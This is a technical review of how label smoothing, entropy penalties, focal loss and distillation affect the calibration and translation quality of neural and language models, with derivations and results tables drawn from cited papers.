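Meister, Salesky and Cotterell (2020), in *Generalized Entropy Regularization*, prove that label smoothing rules out sparse distributions, in which some tokens have a probability of exactly zero. This is because the second term of the loss becomes infinite if any pᵢ reaches zero. They consider this restriction undesirable for language generation, where most tokens are impossible at any given point, and recommend other entropy penalties from a wider family.

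A softmax never produces exact zeros, so the practical concern is the total probability of the impossible tokens, which is α for a model that matches its smoothed targets. Beam search rarely selects these tokens, but with α = 0.1, a program that samples at temperature 1 would pick a token at random from the entire vocabulary about once in ten steps. It would have only a 12 percent chance of drawing 20 tokens without such a random pick.

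Real models don't match the targets that closely, and many sampling programs exclude unlikely tokens. Still, anyone who samples from a smoothed model should exclude them or subtract δ as Liang and colleagues do.

### Fine-tuning large language models

Smoothing should also help in instruction tuning, where small and sometimes repeated data sets encourage overconfidence. Huang, Lu and Zeng fine-tuned three base models on three sets of instructions, with and without smoothing at α = 0.1. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, the results were:

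| Model | Instructions | Accuracy, without → with smoothing | ECE, without → with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Alpaca | 0.579 → 0.590 | 0.134 → 0.094 |
| Mistral 7B | Tulu 3 | 0.600 → 0.603 | 0.096 → 0.028 |
| Mistral 7B | OpenHermes | 0.602 → 0.602 | 0.071 → 0.014 |
| Llama 3 8B | Alpaca | 0.638 → 0.636 | 0.113 → 0.073 |
| Llama 3 8B | Tulu 3 | 0.651 → 0.646 | 0.050 → 0.012 |
| Llama 3 8B | OpenHermes | 0.654 → 0.646 | 0.038 → 0.016 |
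| Gemma 2 2B | Alpaca | 0.528 → 0.532 | 0.343 → 0.125 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Tulu 3 | 0.533 → 0.531 | 0.341 → 0.020 |
| Gemma 2 2B | OpenHermes | 0.541 → 0.542 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

Smoothing lowered the ECE in every case, and accuracy changed by about one percentage point at most. The results on two other multiple-choice tests, of common sense and school science, point the same way. (On the common-sense test, the figures for Mistral and Gemma after training on Alpaca are identical to three decimal places, which is probably a copying error.)

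In a follow-up covering many more languages, *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned similar models on instructions in widely used languages and tested them on translated questions in up to 42 languages. Without smoothing, models became more confident even in languages missing from the instructions, such as Yoruba, although their accuracy there didn't improve. Smoothing lowered the average ECE in all twelve comparisons, but by widely varying amounts. For Gemma 2 2B trained on OpenHermes, ECE fell from 0.317 to 0.044 on questions with four options. For Llama 3.1 8B trained on the same data, it fell only from 0.159 to 0.153 on a harder test with up to ten options.

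Accuracy fell by at most half a percentage point on average, though according to the paper, strong smoothing can reduce it more. In one case accuracy rose from 0.259 to 0.350. The paper doesn't explain this increase, and smoothing alone seems unlikely to have produced it.

Multiple-choice tests favor label smoothing because the evaluation rescales the options' probabilities to sum to one, which cancels the factor 1 − α. For example, if smoothing has turned 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.54 and 0.36, rescaling restores the original values. The test therefore measures the benefit of smaller logits but not the underconfidence that smoothing causes. Both effects would appear in the raw token probabilities of free text, so these results don't show that smoothing calibrates a chatbot's longer answers. The main results of both papers also lack a comparison with a fitted temperature, which would be the obvious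 alternative and take less compute.

Uniform smoothing also adds no knowledge about which alternatives are good. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) object that ordinary fine-tuning treats every token except the demonstrated one as equally wrong. Uniform smoothing still does this. They instead take soft targets from the model itself, after showing it the correct response. Based on an analysis of individual tokens, they attribute the resulting gains in accuracy to the targets keeping probability on plausible alternatives, and not to simple smoothing.

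### Small models with large vocabularies

When Huang, Lu and Zeng fine-tuned Llama 3 models of three sizes on the same instructions, label smoothing clearly improved the calibration of the 8-billion-parameter model but had less effect on the 3-billion model and much less on the 1-billion model.

They explain this through entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability. A language model computes its logits by multiplying an internal vector of D numbers by a matrix. If no number in the vector exceeds a size σ_h, and the matrix can stretch a vector by at most σ_C, the logits together can have a length of at most ρ√D, where ρ = σ_C × σ_h. This length limits how far one logit can rise above the rest. The most concentrated distribution within the limit has one high logit and K − 1 equal low ones, with a gap of

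g = ρ√(DK/(K − 1))

The top token's probability is then 1/(1 + (K − 1)e^(−g)). If the largest possible gap g is 10, this probability can reach 0.41 with a vocabulary size K of 32,000, but only 0.08 with 256,000, because many more tokens share the remainder. A model with a short internal vector and a large vocabulary should therefore be less prone to overconfidence, which leaves less for smoothing to correct.

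The mathematics is correct, but the limit matters only if ρ is small, and the argument does not show that training keeps it small. At a gap of 15, the top token can reach 0.93 even with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. The evidence is also mixed. Smoothing changed the first Gemma 2B less than Llama 3.2 1B, which has a smaller vocabulary, as the argument predicts. But Gemma 2 2B, described in an earlier section as an exception to the argument, gained the most from smoothing.

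Model size and vocabulary size don't reliably predict whether smoothing will help. A more direct test is to measure the signed gap (confidence minus accuracy) of a model fine-tuned without smoothing. If the gap isn't positive, the model has no overall overconfidence for smoothing to correct.

### Memory

Smoothing can also increase the memory needed for fine-tuning. The ordinary loss uses only the correct token's logit and the logarithm of the softmax's denominator. Memory-efficient implementations compute the denominator in blocks and never store the full table of logits. The smoothed loss also needs the average of all K logits, which these implementations often don't provide.

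The table of logits is large. For 8,192 tokens of text and a vocabulary of 256,000 it has about two billion entries. Huang, Lu and Zeng wrote a program that adds up the logits block by block along with the denominator, and measured the peak memory and the time to compute the loss and its gradients for such a batch:

| Program | α = 0 | α above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PyTorch | 28,000 MB, 96 ms | 28,000 MB, 105 ms |
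| Compiled PyTorch | 8,000 MB, 55 ms | 16,000 MB, 62 ms |
| Existing memory-saving program | 1,164 MB, 72 ms | not supported |
| Huang, Lu and Zeng's program | 1,164 MB, 73 ms | 1,164 MB, 73 ms |

Label smoothing doubles memory use in the compiled version but adds almost none in the new program, so the extra memory comes from the software rather than the method itself.

### Separating right answers from wrong ones

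Many systems use confidence to decide which predictions to accept and which to pass to a person. This requires the model to be more confident in its right predictions than in its wrong ones, and smoothing can weaken that ability even while it improves accuracy. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trained image models that differed only in α. Smoothing slightly reduced the error rate when all predictions were accepted, but increased it when only the most confident ones were, and the increase was larger with more smoothing.

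In one test they mixed ordinary photographs with sketches, which the classifier had not trained on, and accepted the most confident tenth of its predictions:

| α | Errors among 9,088 accepted predictions | Error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 168 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 470 | 5.2 |
| 0.2 | 774 | 8.5 |
| 0.3 | 905 | 10.0 |

Most of the additional errors were on sketches. The error rate on accepted sketches was 17.8 percent with α = 0.1 and 6.4 percent without smoothing.

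The cause lies in the gradient. Smoothing adds an extra term to the gradient on the top class's logit, which on average is

α × (probability that the prediction is right) − α/K

Suppose a model makes two predictions with the same confidence, but one has a 99 percent chance of being right and the other has a 60 percent chance. With α = 0.1 and a large K, label smoothing adds about 0.099 to the expected gradient on the first prediction's logit and 0.060 on the second's. A positive gradient pushes the logit down, so smoothing lowers confidence more in the prediction that is more likely to be right.

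If the model fitted its smoothed targets perfectly, smoothing would preserve the order, since (1 − α)q + α/K increases with q. Smoothing damages the order because models fit some kinds of input better than others, which is also why the damage was greatest for unfamiliar sketches.

Xia and colleagues largely reversed the damage without retraining, using a method called logit normalisation. It subtracts the mean from the logits, divides them by a measure of their overall size, and uses the largest result in place of the confidence. This works because, among a smoothed model's predictions with equal confidence, the wrong ones tend to have larger top logits, and the division lowers their score. The method did little for models trained without smoothing. The score can rank predictions but isn't a probability, so a system that also shows users a confidence still needs a calibrated one.

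Most of this evidence comes from image classification and from labelling street scenes pixel by pixel, and none of it comes from models that generate text. But the explanation depends only on the loss, so it should apply to next-token predictions too. A team that smooths a translation model to flag doubtful words should check how many errors remain among the accepted words, because a lower ECE doesn't guarantee fewer such errors.

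## Penalising confident predictions

A confidence penalty leaves the one-hot target unchanged and adds a loss term that depends only on the model's probabilities. Researchers in reinforcement learning had long used such a term to stop an agent from settling on one action too early. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, tried it in supervised training, including translation, speech recognition and language modelling.

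The term is the entropy of the model's distribution:

H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and log K when all K tokens have equal shares. With logits of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for "big", "large", "great" and "tall", it is 0.95, out of a maximum of 1.39 for four candidates. With the overgrown logits of 12, 8, 4 and 0 it is only 0.09. The loss subtracts β times the entropy, so the model pays less when it spreads its probability:

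L = −log p_c − β H(p)

∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ − β pᵢ (−log pᵢ − H(p))

### The same divergence in opposite directions

Pereyra and colleagues point out a close relation to label smoothing. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions depends on which one comes first. With u for the uniform distribution,

KL(u‖p) = −log K − (1/K) Σᵢ log pᵢ

KL(p‖u) = log K − H(p)

Label smoothing is equivalent to adding a multiple of KL(u ‖ p) to the ordinary loss, apart from scaling and a constant, where u is the uniform distribution over labels and p is the model's predicted distribution. The confidence penalty adds a multiple of the reverse divergence, KL(p ‖ u), apart from a constant.

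The direction determines which tokens gain. The table shows how each method changes the push on the overgrown model's logits when "big" is the right token:

| Token | Probability | Smoothing, α = 0.1 | Penalty, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| big | 0.982 | −0.075 | −0.073 |
| large | 0.018 | +0.025 | +0.071 |
| great | 0.0003 | +0.025 | +0.003 |
| tall | 0.000006 | +0.025 | +0.0001 |

Smoothing and the penalty push the logit for "big" down by about the same amount. Smoothing raises every other logit equally, while the penalty applies nearly all of its upward push to "large", the only other word to which the model assigns substantial probability.

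The direction also matters for zeros. KL(u‖p) becomes infinite if any token's probability reaches zero, whereas KL(p‖u) never exceeds log K.

### Results on text and speech

Pereyra and colleagues searched for the best α and β on each task. The smoothing here is uniform:

| Task | Score | Neither | Smoothing | Penalty | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling, Penn Treebank | Perplexity | 78.4 | 76.6 | 74.7 | 2.0 |
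| English–German, no dropout | BLEU | 21.24 | 22.42 | 22.52 | 2.5 |
| English–German, with dropout | BLEU | 23.41 | 23.52 | 23.4 | 2.5 |
| Speech, TIMIT | Phoneme error rate (%) | 23.2 | 21.6 | 22.0 | 1.0 |
| Speech, *Wall Street Journal* | Word error rate (%) | 14.2 | 11.3 | 12.7 | – |

The penalty clearly outperformed smoothing in language modelling but did clearly worse on the *Wall Street Journal* recordings, where unigram smoothing had the lowest error rate, 11.0 percent. In translation, both methods added over a point of BLEU to a model without dropout and almost nothing to a model with it. The translation experiments covered only three values of β (0.5, 2.5 and 4.5), so a better setting may exist.

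Pereyra and colleagues didn't report calibration errors, but Lee, Cheung and Zhang (2022) did in *Adaptive Label Smoothing with Self-Knowledge in Natural Language Generation*. They trained Transformers on three translation data sets with β = 0.78, a value taken from earlier work. The penalty raised BLEU by 2.50, 0.93 and 1.15 points, but it also raised the ECE from between 13 and 15 percent to between 44 and 48 percent. Lee and colleagues attribute the higher ECE to underconfidence.

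### How far the penalty lowers confidence

A short calculation, which is not theirs, shows why β = 0.78 has this effect. Suppose the right token is certain, as it is for a context that occurs once in the training set. Let the model give it probability q and share the rest evenly among the other K − 1 tokens, which gives the highest entropy for that q. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

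1/q = β ln( q(K − 1) / (1 − q) )

The left side is the pull of cross-entropy towards a higher q, and the right side is the pull of the penalty towards a lower one. For a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens the solutions are:

| β | Confidence in a certain token |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.99998 |
| 0.08 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.78 | 0.17 |

At β = 0.78, a model that fits its training objective gives its top prediction a probability of only 0.17 even when just one token is possible, and less when several are. If such a model gets 65 percent of tokens right, its accuracy exceeds its confidence by at least 48 percentage points, which is the size of the error Lee and colleagues found.

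BLEU can still rise because the penalty preserves the ranking of tokens by probability. Each of the 9,999 wrong tokens gets a probability of about 0.00008, so the right token is still 2,000 times as probable as any other. The penalty also limits overfitting, which can improve the choice of token.

Beam search needs a length correction at this strength, though. Each token the model is certain of lowers a translation's log-probability by 1.8, while a misplaced end token lowers it by 9.4. Without the correction, an empty translation would outrank any output of six or more tokens.

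Meister and colleagues measured entropies that fit the calculation fairly well. They trained translation models with β = 0.28, 0.76 and 0.95 and divided the average entropy by its maximum, log K. The formula predicts ratios of about 0.67, 0.88 and 0.90 when the next token is certain, and they measured 0.55, 0.81 and 0.86.

The same β lowers confidence more when the vocabulary is larger. At β = 0.1, the confidence in a token that is certain to come next is 0.89 with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, 0.83 with 32,000 and 0.76 with 150,000. With label smoothing at α = 0.1, it is about 0.9 for all three vocabulary sizes.

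The formula can't be what Pereyra and colleagues' program computed, at least not on the same scale. At β = 2.0 with 10,000 words, even a word that was certain to come next would get a probability of 0.07, and perplexity would have become far worse instead of improving. Meister and colleagues call their notation imprecise. A value of β from one paper therefore applies to another program only if both average the two terms of the loss in the same way.

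### A family that contains both methods

Meister and colleagues built a family of penalties with the confidence penalty at one end and label smoothing at the other. They call its parameter α, but since α is the smoothing rate here, write s for it:

J_s = [ H((1 − s)u + s p) − (1 − s) H(u) − s H(p) ] / ( s(1 − s) )

The numerator measures how much more spread out a mixture of u and p is than the two are on average. J_s approaches KL(p‖u), the confidence penalty, as s approaches 0, and KL(u‖p), the label smoothing term, as s approaches 1. The training loss is the cross-entropy plus β × J_s.

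They trained Transformers with many combinations of s and β. The BLEU scores below are for the best settings, with the tuned α or β in brackets:

| Method | German–English, WMT'14 | German–English, IWSLT'14 | French–English, TED talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.1 | 35.7 | 35.2 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.1 | 31.3 | 36.9 | 36.5 |
| Smoothing, tuned | 31.7 (0.26) | 37.2 (0.33) | 37.5 (0.41) |
| Penalty, tuned | 31.6 (0.28) | 37.5 (0.76) | 37.4 (0.95) |
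| Best s and β | 32.0 | 37.5 | 37.6 |

Once tuned, the two methods differ by at most 0.3 BLEU. Tuning matters more than the choice between them, and the best smoothing rates are well above the usual 0.1.

The good models have similar entropy. BLEU first rises with entropy and then falls, and the curve looks similar for every s. Meister and colleagues measured how strongly entropy and s are each related to BLEU using normalised mutual information, which is 0 for unrelated quantities and 1 when one determines the other. It was about 0.25 for entropy and 0.05 for s. Entropy is therefore a much better predictor of BLEU than s, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. In a statistical test, s still made some difference between models of equal entropy.

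Models with the highest entropy translate acceptably only when a search looks for the most probable output. In an experiment by Meister and colleagues, the models with the lowest entropy averaged 34.3 BLEU with a beam width of 5, and those with the highest averaged 34.6. When the translations were sampled at random instead, the averages fell to 26.0 for the lowest-entropy models and 1.5 for the highest. By the calculation above, a model trained with β = 0.78 would draw a wrong token in 83 percent of steps even where the right one is certain.

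### The case against label smoothing

Meister and colleagues recommend the confidence penalty, or another member of the family with s below 1, over label smoothing, partly because smoothing is harder to tune. Near the penalty's end of the family, a much wider range of β values gave models within 0.4 BLEU of the best one.

The range of β that suits calibration is narrow, because confidence in a token that is certain drops from 0.97 at β = 0.08 to 0.53 at β = 0.2. The values that gave the best BLEU lie far outside this range. Meister and colleagues suggest that more entropy brings a model closer to the true probabilities, but they infer this from BLEU and likelihood ratios, and Lee and colleagues' ECE figures contradict it for β = 0.78.

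Their other reason is that smoothing rules out probabilities of zero. They compared models of nearly equal entropy. With the penalty, 54 percent of words had a probability below 0.00005, and 0.7 percent had one below 0.0000003. With smoothing, the shares were 38 percent and zero.

The penalty allows zero probabilities, since the entropy stays finite, but it hardly ever produces them. The entropy's slope is infinite at zero, so giving an impossible token a little probability always lowers the loss. At β = 0.1 and K = 10,000, the impossible tokens together get a probability of 0.11, slightly more than under label smoothing with α = 0.1. This objection to smoothing therefore applies almost as much to the penalty.

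Smoothing can also work in models that do produce zeros. Peters and Martins (2021), in *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space*, replaced the softmax with entmax, a function that gives unlikely tokens a probability of exactly zero. They rewrote the smoothed loss as the ordinary loss plus

α × (logit of the right token − average logit)

and a constant. This stays finite because the logits do, whatever the probabilities are. They then trained translation models both ways. "Empty" is the share of sentences for which the model gave an empty translation a higher probability than the beam search output:

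| Output function | α | German–English: ECE, empty (%) | Romanian–English: ECE, empty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0 | 0.146, 8.1 | 0.166, 9.1 |
| Softmax | 0.1 | 0.078, 22.2 | 0.102, 54.0 |
| Entmax | 0 | 0.123, 0.5 | 0.133, 0.2 |
| Entmax | 0.1 | 0.049, 1.0 | 0.102, 35.1 |

Smoothing lowered the ECE with either function. It also made empty translations more probable, although with entmax the effect varied widely across language pairs and runs. Both can happen because this ECE covers only the top token, while the harm comes from smoothing's effect on improbable tokens.

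### Entropy terms in large language models

Recent work on language models has mostly used entropy terms to keep a model exploring during reinforcement learning, not to calibrate it, and plain versions have done poorly. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a strength of 0.005 made the entropy of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model explode, while 0.001 did not. These strengths weigh entropy against a reward, so they aren't comparable with β above. *TRE* (2026) attributes the poor results to vocabularies of about 150,000 tokens, nearly all of them wrong at any given point, and to small risks that add up over a long output. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) addresses this by computing the entropy over a reduced set of tokens and adjusting the strength automatically.

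The same problem appears in supervised fine-tuning. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a plain entropy term raised the entropy of all tokens alike, including those the model should predict with high confidence. The extra entropy didn't increase the share of problems solved in at least one of 32 attempts.

Some researchers now penalise high entropy instead of low entropy. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) does this when fine-tuning on solutions that a program has checked, because the model needs only one correct solution, not every possible one. This may improve accuracy, but it also raises confidence, so calibration is worth checking afterwards.

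### Focal loss and other added terms

Focal loss, which computer vision researchers introduced for detecting objects, reduces the weight of tokens that the model already predicts well:

L = −(1 − p_c)^γ log p_c

With γ = 3, the focal loss gradient is 38 percent of the cross-entropy gradient at p_c = 0.5 and only 0.4 percent at p_c = 0.9. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues, 2020) proves that a general form of this loss is never smaller than KL(y‖p) − γH(p), where y is the target. The entropy term links focal loss to the confidence penalty. But focal loss on a memorised token is still lowest at a confidence of 1, so unlike the penalty, it slows the growth of the logits without limiting their size. It also distorts real uncertainty. If translators choose between two words 60 to 40, the loss with γ = 3 is lowest when the model predicts about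 53 to 47.

Mukhoti and colleagues trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-100 images and measured an ECE of 17.5 percent with cross-entropy, 7.8 with label smoothing and 5.1 with focal loss. Temperature scaling reduced these to 3.4, 4.0 and 2.0. But focal loss raised the ECE from 7.4 to 16.1 percent when the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Mukhoti and colleagues tested only classifiers, not models that generate text.

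In *VOLTA*, Ray and Srivastava (2026) question the value of added loss terms in general. They started from an image classifier with four such terms, which separate the classes, reconstruct class representations and pull images of the same class together. They removed each term in turn and retrained three times on CIFAR-10. The ECE was 0.024 with all four terms and between 0.022 and 0.024 with one removed, and no difference was significant.

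The result provides little evidence about the methods discussed here, because none of the four terms is an entropy penalty, label smoothing or focal loss, the study includes no sequence models, and three runs can reveal only large effects. The method in the study most similar to a confidence penalty is a rival method that penalises the variance of the logits. Its ECE was 0.089, compared with 0.027 for temperature scaling.

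### Choosing β

The equation for a certain token also gives a starting value for β:

β = 1 / ( q ln( q(K − 1) / (1 − q) ) )

Here q should be the accuracy of an unpenalised model's near-certain predictions on held-out data. That accuracy was 0.82 in Kumar and Sarawagi's English–Vietnamese model, which gives β = 0.11 with a vocabulary of 10,000. Real models don't fit their objective exactly, so it is worth training with a few values above and below this β and comparing the signed gap as well as BLEU.

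Meister and colleagues suggest tuning for a particular entropy instead of a particular β. For calibration, a natural target is the model's cross-entropy on held-out text, as in Cao and colleagues' check. When the next token is certain and β = 0.78, the entropy is 8.1, far above the cross-entropy of 1.8.

Pereyra and colleagues also describe a version that is less sensitive to β. It applies the penalty only when the entropy falls below a threshold Γ:

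L = −log p_c + β max(0, Γ − H(p))

They print the second term with a minus sign, which would reward confidence. With K = 10,000 and Γ = 1.25, any β above about 0.1 keeps the model's confidence at 0.90 even when the correct token is certain. They found that this version trained faster, but used the simpler one in most experiments to avoid a second setting.

A penalty that is too strong is easy to recognise in a reliability diagram. The points lie above the diagonal and cluster on the left because the model never reaches high confidence. With β = 0.78 and ten equal-width bins, nearly all tokens would fall into the lowest two bins. The signed gap is also negative.

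A temperature below 1 can correct much of the underconfidence without retraining. In the calculation for β = 0.78, T = 0.65 raises the confidence in a certain token from 0.17 to 0.92. In practice, T = 0.5 lowered the ECE of Mukhoti and colleagues' film review classifier from 16.1 to 1.8 percent. A translation team could therefore choose β for the best BLEU and fit T afterwards, although Müller and colleagues' results with label smoothing suggest that the likelihood may not fully recover.

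## Training on a teacher's probabilities

Distillation trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the probabilities that a trained network, the teacher, assigns to the tokens. These probabilities contain information about which alternatives are plausible, whereas label smoothing lowers a model's confidence without that information. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean popularized distillation in 2015 as a way to compress a large network into a small one.

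### The loss and its gradient

Let qᵢ be the teacher's probability for token i, and λ the weight on the teacher. The student's loss is

L = −(1 − λ) log p_c − λ Σᵢ qᵢ log pᵢ

This is the cross-entropy with the mixed target (1 − λ)yᵢ + λqᵢ, so the gradient is again a simple difference:

∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − (1 − λ)yᵢ − λqᵢ

If the teacher gives every token the same probability, 1/K, the target is the same as in label smoothing with α = λ, as Lee and colleagues point out. With a real teacher, the amount of smoothing and the tokens that gain probability from it vary by position.

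Suppose the student gives the right token a probability of 0.95, the teacher gives it 0.70, and λ is 0.5. With the hard label alone, the gradient on the token's logit is 0.95 − 1 = −0.05, so training pushes the student's confidence up. With the mixed target of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.85, the gradient is 0.95 − 0.85 = +0.10, so training pushes the confidence down.

Distillation also gives the wrong tokens different targets from one another. In the translation example, a teacher with logits of 3, 2, 1 and 0 gives "big", "large", "great" and "tall" probabilities of 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032. If "big" is correct and λ is 0.5, the student's targets are 0.822, 0.118, 0.044 and 0.016. Uniform smoothing that left "big" at 0.822 would give each of the other three 0.059.

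Distillation reduces overconfidence only if the teacher is less confident than the student. A teacher that has memorised the same training sentences gives their tokens probabilities close to 1, so mixing its probabilities with the one-hot labels produces a target that is still almost one-hot.

### What the temperature does

Many versions of the loss divide the logits of both models by a temperature T in the second term:

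L = −(1 − λ) log p_c − λT² Σᵢ qᵢ(T) log pᵢ(T)

The factor T² keeps the teacher's influence roughly constant, because the gradient of the sum shrinks by about that much as T grows.

An overconfident teacher might assign four words logits of 12, 8, 4 and 0. At temperature T = 1, the last two words, "great" and "tall", get probabilities of 0.0003 and 0.000006, and the student learns almost nothing from the difference. At T = 4, the logits become 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the teacher's whole ranking of the alternatives affects the loss.

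Raising the temperature in this loss does not make the student less confident, because the loss divides both models' logits by T. The student matches the teacher at T = 4 when its logits are also 12, 8, 4 and 0. When the student is then used at T = 1, its confidence in "big" is 0.982, the same as the teacher's. To make the student less confident, one has to divide only the teacher's logits by T, so that the student learns logits of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

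### Token probabilities or generated text

A student can also learn from text the teacher wrote. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) compares the two approaches in translation. In word-level distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities at each position in the human translations. In sequence-level distillation, the teacher translates the training sentences with beam search, and the student trains on these translations with ordinary cross-entropy.

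Their English–German teacher had 221 million parameters and the student 84 million. The last column gives the average probability of the model's own greedy translation:

| Model | BLEU, greedy | BLEU, beam 5 | Perplexity on human translations | Probability of output (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 17.7 | 19.5 | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| Student, no teacher | 14.7 | 17.6 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Student, word-level | 15.4 | 17.7 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
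| Student, sequence-level | 18.9 | 19.0 | 22.7 | 16.9 |
| Student, both | 18.7 | 18.9 | 10.9 | 4.1 |

Sequence-level distillation produced much better translations and much more concentrated probabilities. Kim and Rush did not measure calibration, but the average probability of 16.9 percent in the last column suggests overconfidence. It would be justified only if about one translation in six matched the reference exactly, which is implausible at a BLEU of 19.

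Beam search discards the teacher's uncertainty. If the teacher gives "big" 0.6 and "large" 0.4, its beam search will usually write "big", and a student trained only on "big" learns to give it a probability near 1. That predicts the teacher's output well, but it is about 40 points too high as a prediction of what a human translator would write. Word-level distillation trains the student on the 0.6 and 0.4 directly. Translations sampled at random from the teacher would also convey these probabilities, since about 60 percent would contain "big". Kim and Rush mention sampling but found that the beam search output worked well.

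Losing this uncertainty seems to improve translation quality. Kim and Rush suggest that a small student does better if it models only the translations near the teacher's best one. The student's most probable translation is then easy to find. Beam search added 2.9 BLEU to the student trained without a teacher, but only 0.1 to the sequence-level student. With greedy decoding, the sequence-level student ran ten times as fast as the teacher with beam search.

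In the last row, a compromise, the student learned the teacher's token probabilities on the teacher's own translations. Its perplexity fell from 22.7 to 10.9, and its BLEU hardly changed. The perplexity of an even smaller student, with 49 million parameters, fell only from 64.4 to 44.1.

### A model as its own teacher

In self-distillation the teacher has the same design as the student, and is often a checkpoint, a copy of the student saved earlier in training. An earlier checkpoint can be useful because it has not yet memorised the training tokens, so it may give a token a probability of 0.70 where the current model gives 0.95. Some versions also give the teacher extra information, such as the correct answer.

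Lee and colleagues combined a self-teacher with smoothing that adapts to each token:

1. After every epoch (one pass through the training data), score the model on validation sentences. The checkpoint with the highest BLEU so far becomes the teacher.
2. At every position, compute the entropy H(p) of the student's current probabilities, and set α = 1 − H(p)/log K.
3. Train the student on the target (1 − α)yᵢ + αqᵢ, treating α as a constant when computing the gradient.

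The share α is near 1 where the student is certain and zero where it spreads its probability evenly. Suppose the vocabulary has 10,000 tokens and the student gives the correct token a probability of 0.95 and one other token 0.05. The entropy is 0.20 and α is 0.98. With a teacher probability of 0.70, the target is 0.71 and the gradient is +0.24, more than twice the +0.10 of the earlier example. At a position with entropy 4, α is 0.57, so the human translation has more influence.

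At the start of training, all the student's predictions are uncertain, and it learns almost entirely from the human translations. Lee and colleagues found that the average smoothing rate, α, then rose and levelled off at a different value for each data set, so the rate does not need to be tuned.

### Ten methods compared

Lee and colleagues compared their method with nine others on three translation tasks. Four of these were plain one-hot training, uniform and unigram smoothing, and the confidence penalty. The other five came from earlier papers:

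- LORAS learns the smoothing distribution together with the model.
- TF-KD uses a fully trained model of the same design as the teacher, with λ = 0.9 and T = 20.
- SKD-PRT uses the checkpoint from the previous epoch and raises λ gradually to 0.7.
- SD is self-distillation with λ = 0.3 and T = 4.
- BETA draws a random amount of smoothing for each example, guided by a teacher's predictions.

Each cell gives BLEU, then ECE and MCE in percent. BLEU is the average of three runs:

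| Method | Multi30K, German–English | IWSLT15, English–Vietnamese | IWSLT14, German–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 40.64, 14.95, 26.01 | 30.17, 14.05, 20.38 | 35.96, 12.98, 19.29 |
| Uniform smoothing | 42.54, 9.17, 17.22 | 30.74, 8.53, 12.13 | 36.82, 6.43, 9.98 |
| Unigram smoothing | 42.51, 9.12, 17.78 | 30.79, 7.89, 11.71 | 36.97, 6.12, 9.46 |
| Confidence penalty | 43.14, 48.21, 73.46 | 31.10, 43.94, 59.28 | 37.11, 48.19, 57.58 |
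| LORAS | 41.78, 20.27, 40.86 | 30.13, 12.41, 19.15 | 36.32, 10.54, 15.29 |
| TF-KD | 41.77, 21.18, 42.87 | 30.16, 13.30, 19.29 | 36.35, 12.20, 17.60 |
| SKD-PRT | 41.95, 14.75, 26.69 | 31.20, 9.34, 14.18 | 37.49, 5.63, 8.88 |
| BETA | 41.90, 11.71, 21.90 | 30.47, 9.57, 14.97 | 36.91, 8.63, 13.21 |
| SD | 43.40, 6.87, 12.38 | 30.85, 5.01, 9.64 | 37.35, 7.82, 13.71 |
| Lee and colleagues | 44.39, 4.76, 12.41 | 31.54, 2.15, 4.40 | 37.82, 1.76, 3.64 |

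Their method had the highest BLEU and the lowest ECE on every task. It also had the lowest MCE on two tasks and practically tied with SD on the third.

TF-KD shows that distillation alone doesn't calibrate a model. On IWSLT14 its ECE was 12.20 percent, only slightly lower than with one-hot training, and on Multi30K it was higher than with one-hot training. This is probably because its teacher was fully trained and the high temperature applied to both models led the student to copy the teacher's overly large logits.

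The table doesn't include a one-hot model with a fitted temperature, which would be the alternative requiring the least computation. A temperature calibrated Müller and colleagues' translation model as well as smoothing did, so it might have produced much of the calibration improvement here too. It could not easily have matched the gain of 1.86 BLEU on IWSLT14. The competing methods were also at some disadvantage, because Lee and colleagues took several of those methods' settings from earlier papers, some of them about images, while their own method needed no such setting.

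### Better translations with worse calibration

Lee and colleagues also tested parts of their method separately on IWSLT14:

| Smoothing share | Smoothing towards | BLEU | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.96 | 12.98 |
| Fixed | Self-teacher | 36.27 | 13.56 |
| Adaptive | Uniform distribution | 37.30 | 18.76 |
| Rising steadily during training | Self-teacher | 37.52 | 5.58 |
| Adaptive | Self-teacher with best validation loss | 37.74 | 1.30 |
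| Adaptive | Self-teacher with best validation BLEU | 37.82 | 1.76 |

Adaptive smoothing towards the uniform distribution raised BLEU by 1.34 points but made calibration worse than it was without smoothing, a problem that BLEU alone would not have revealed.

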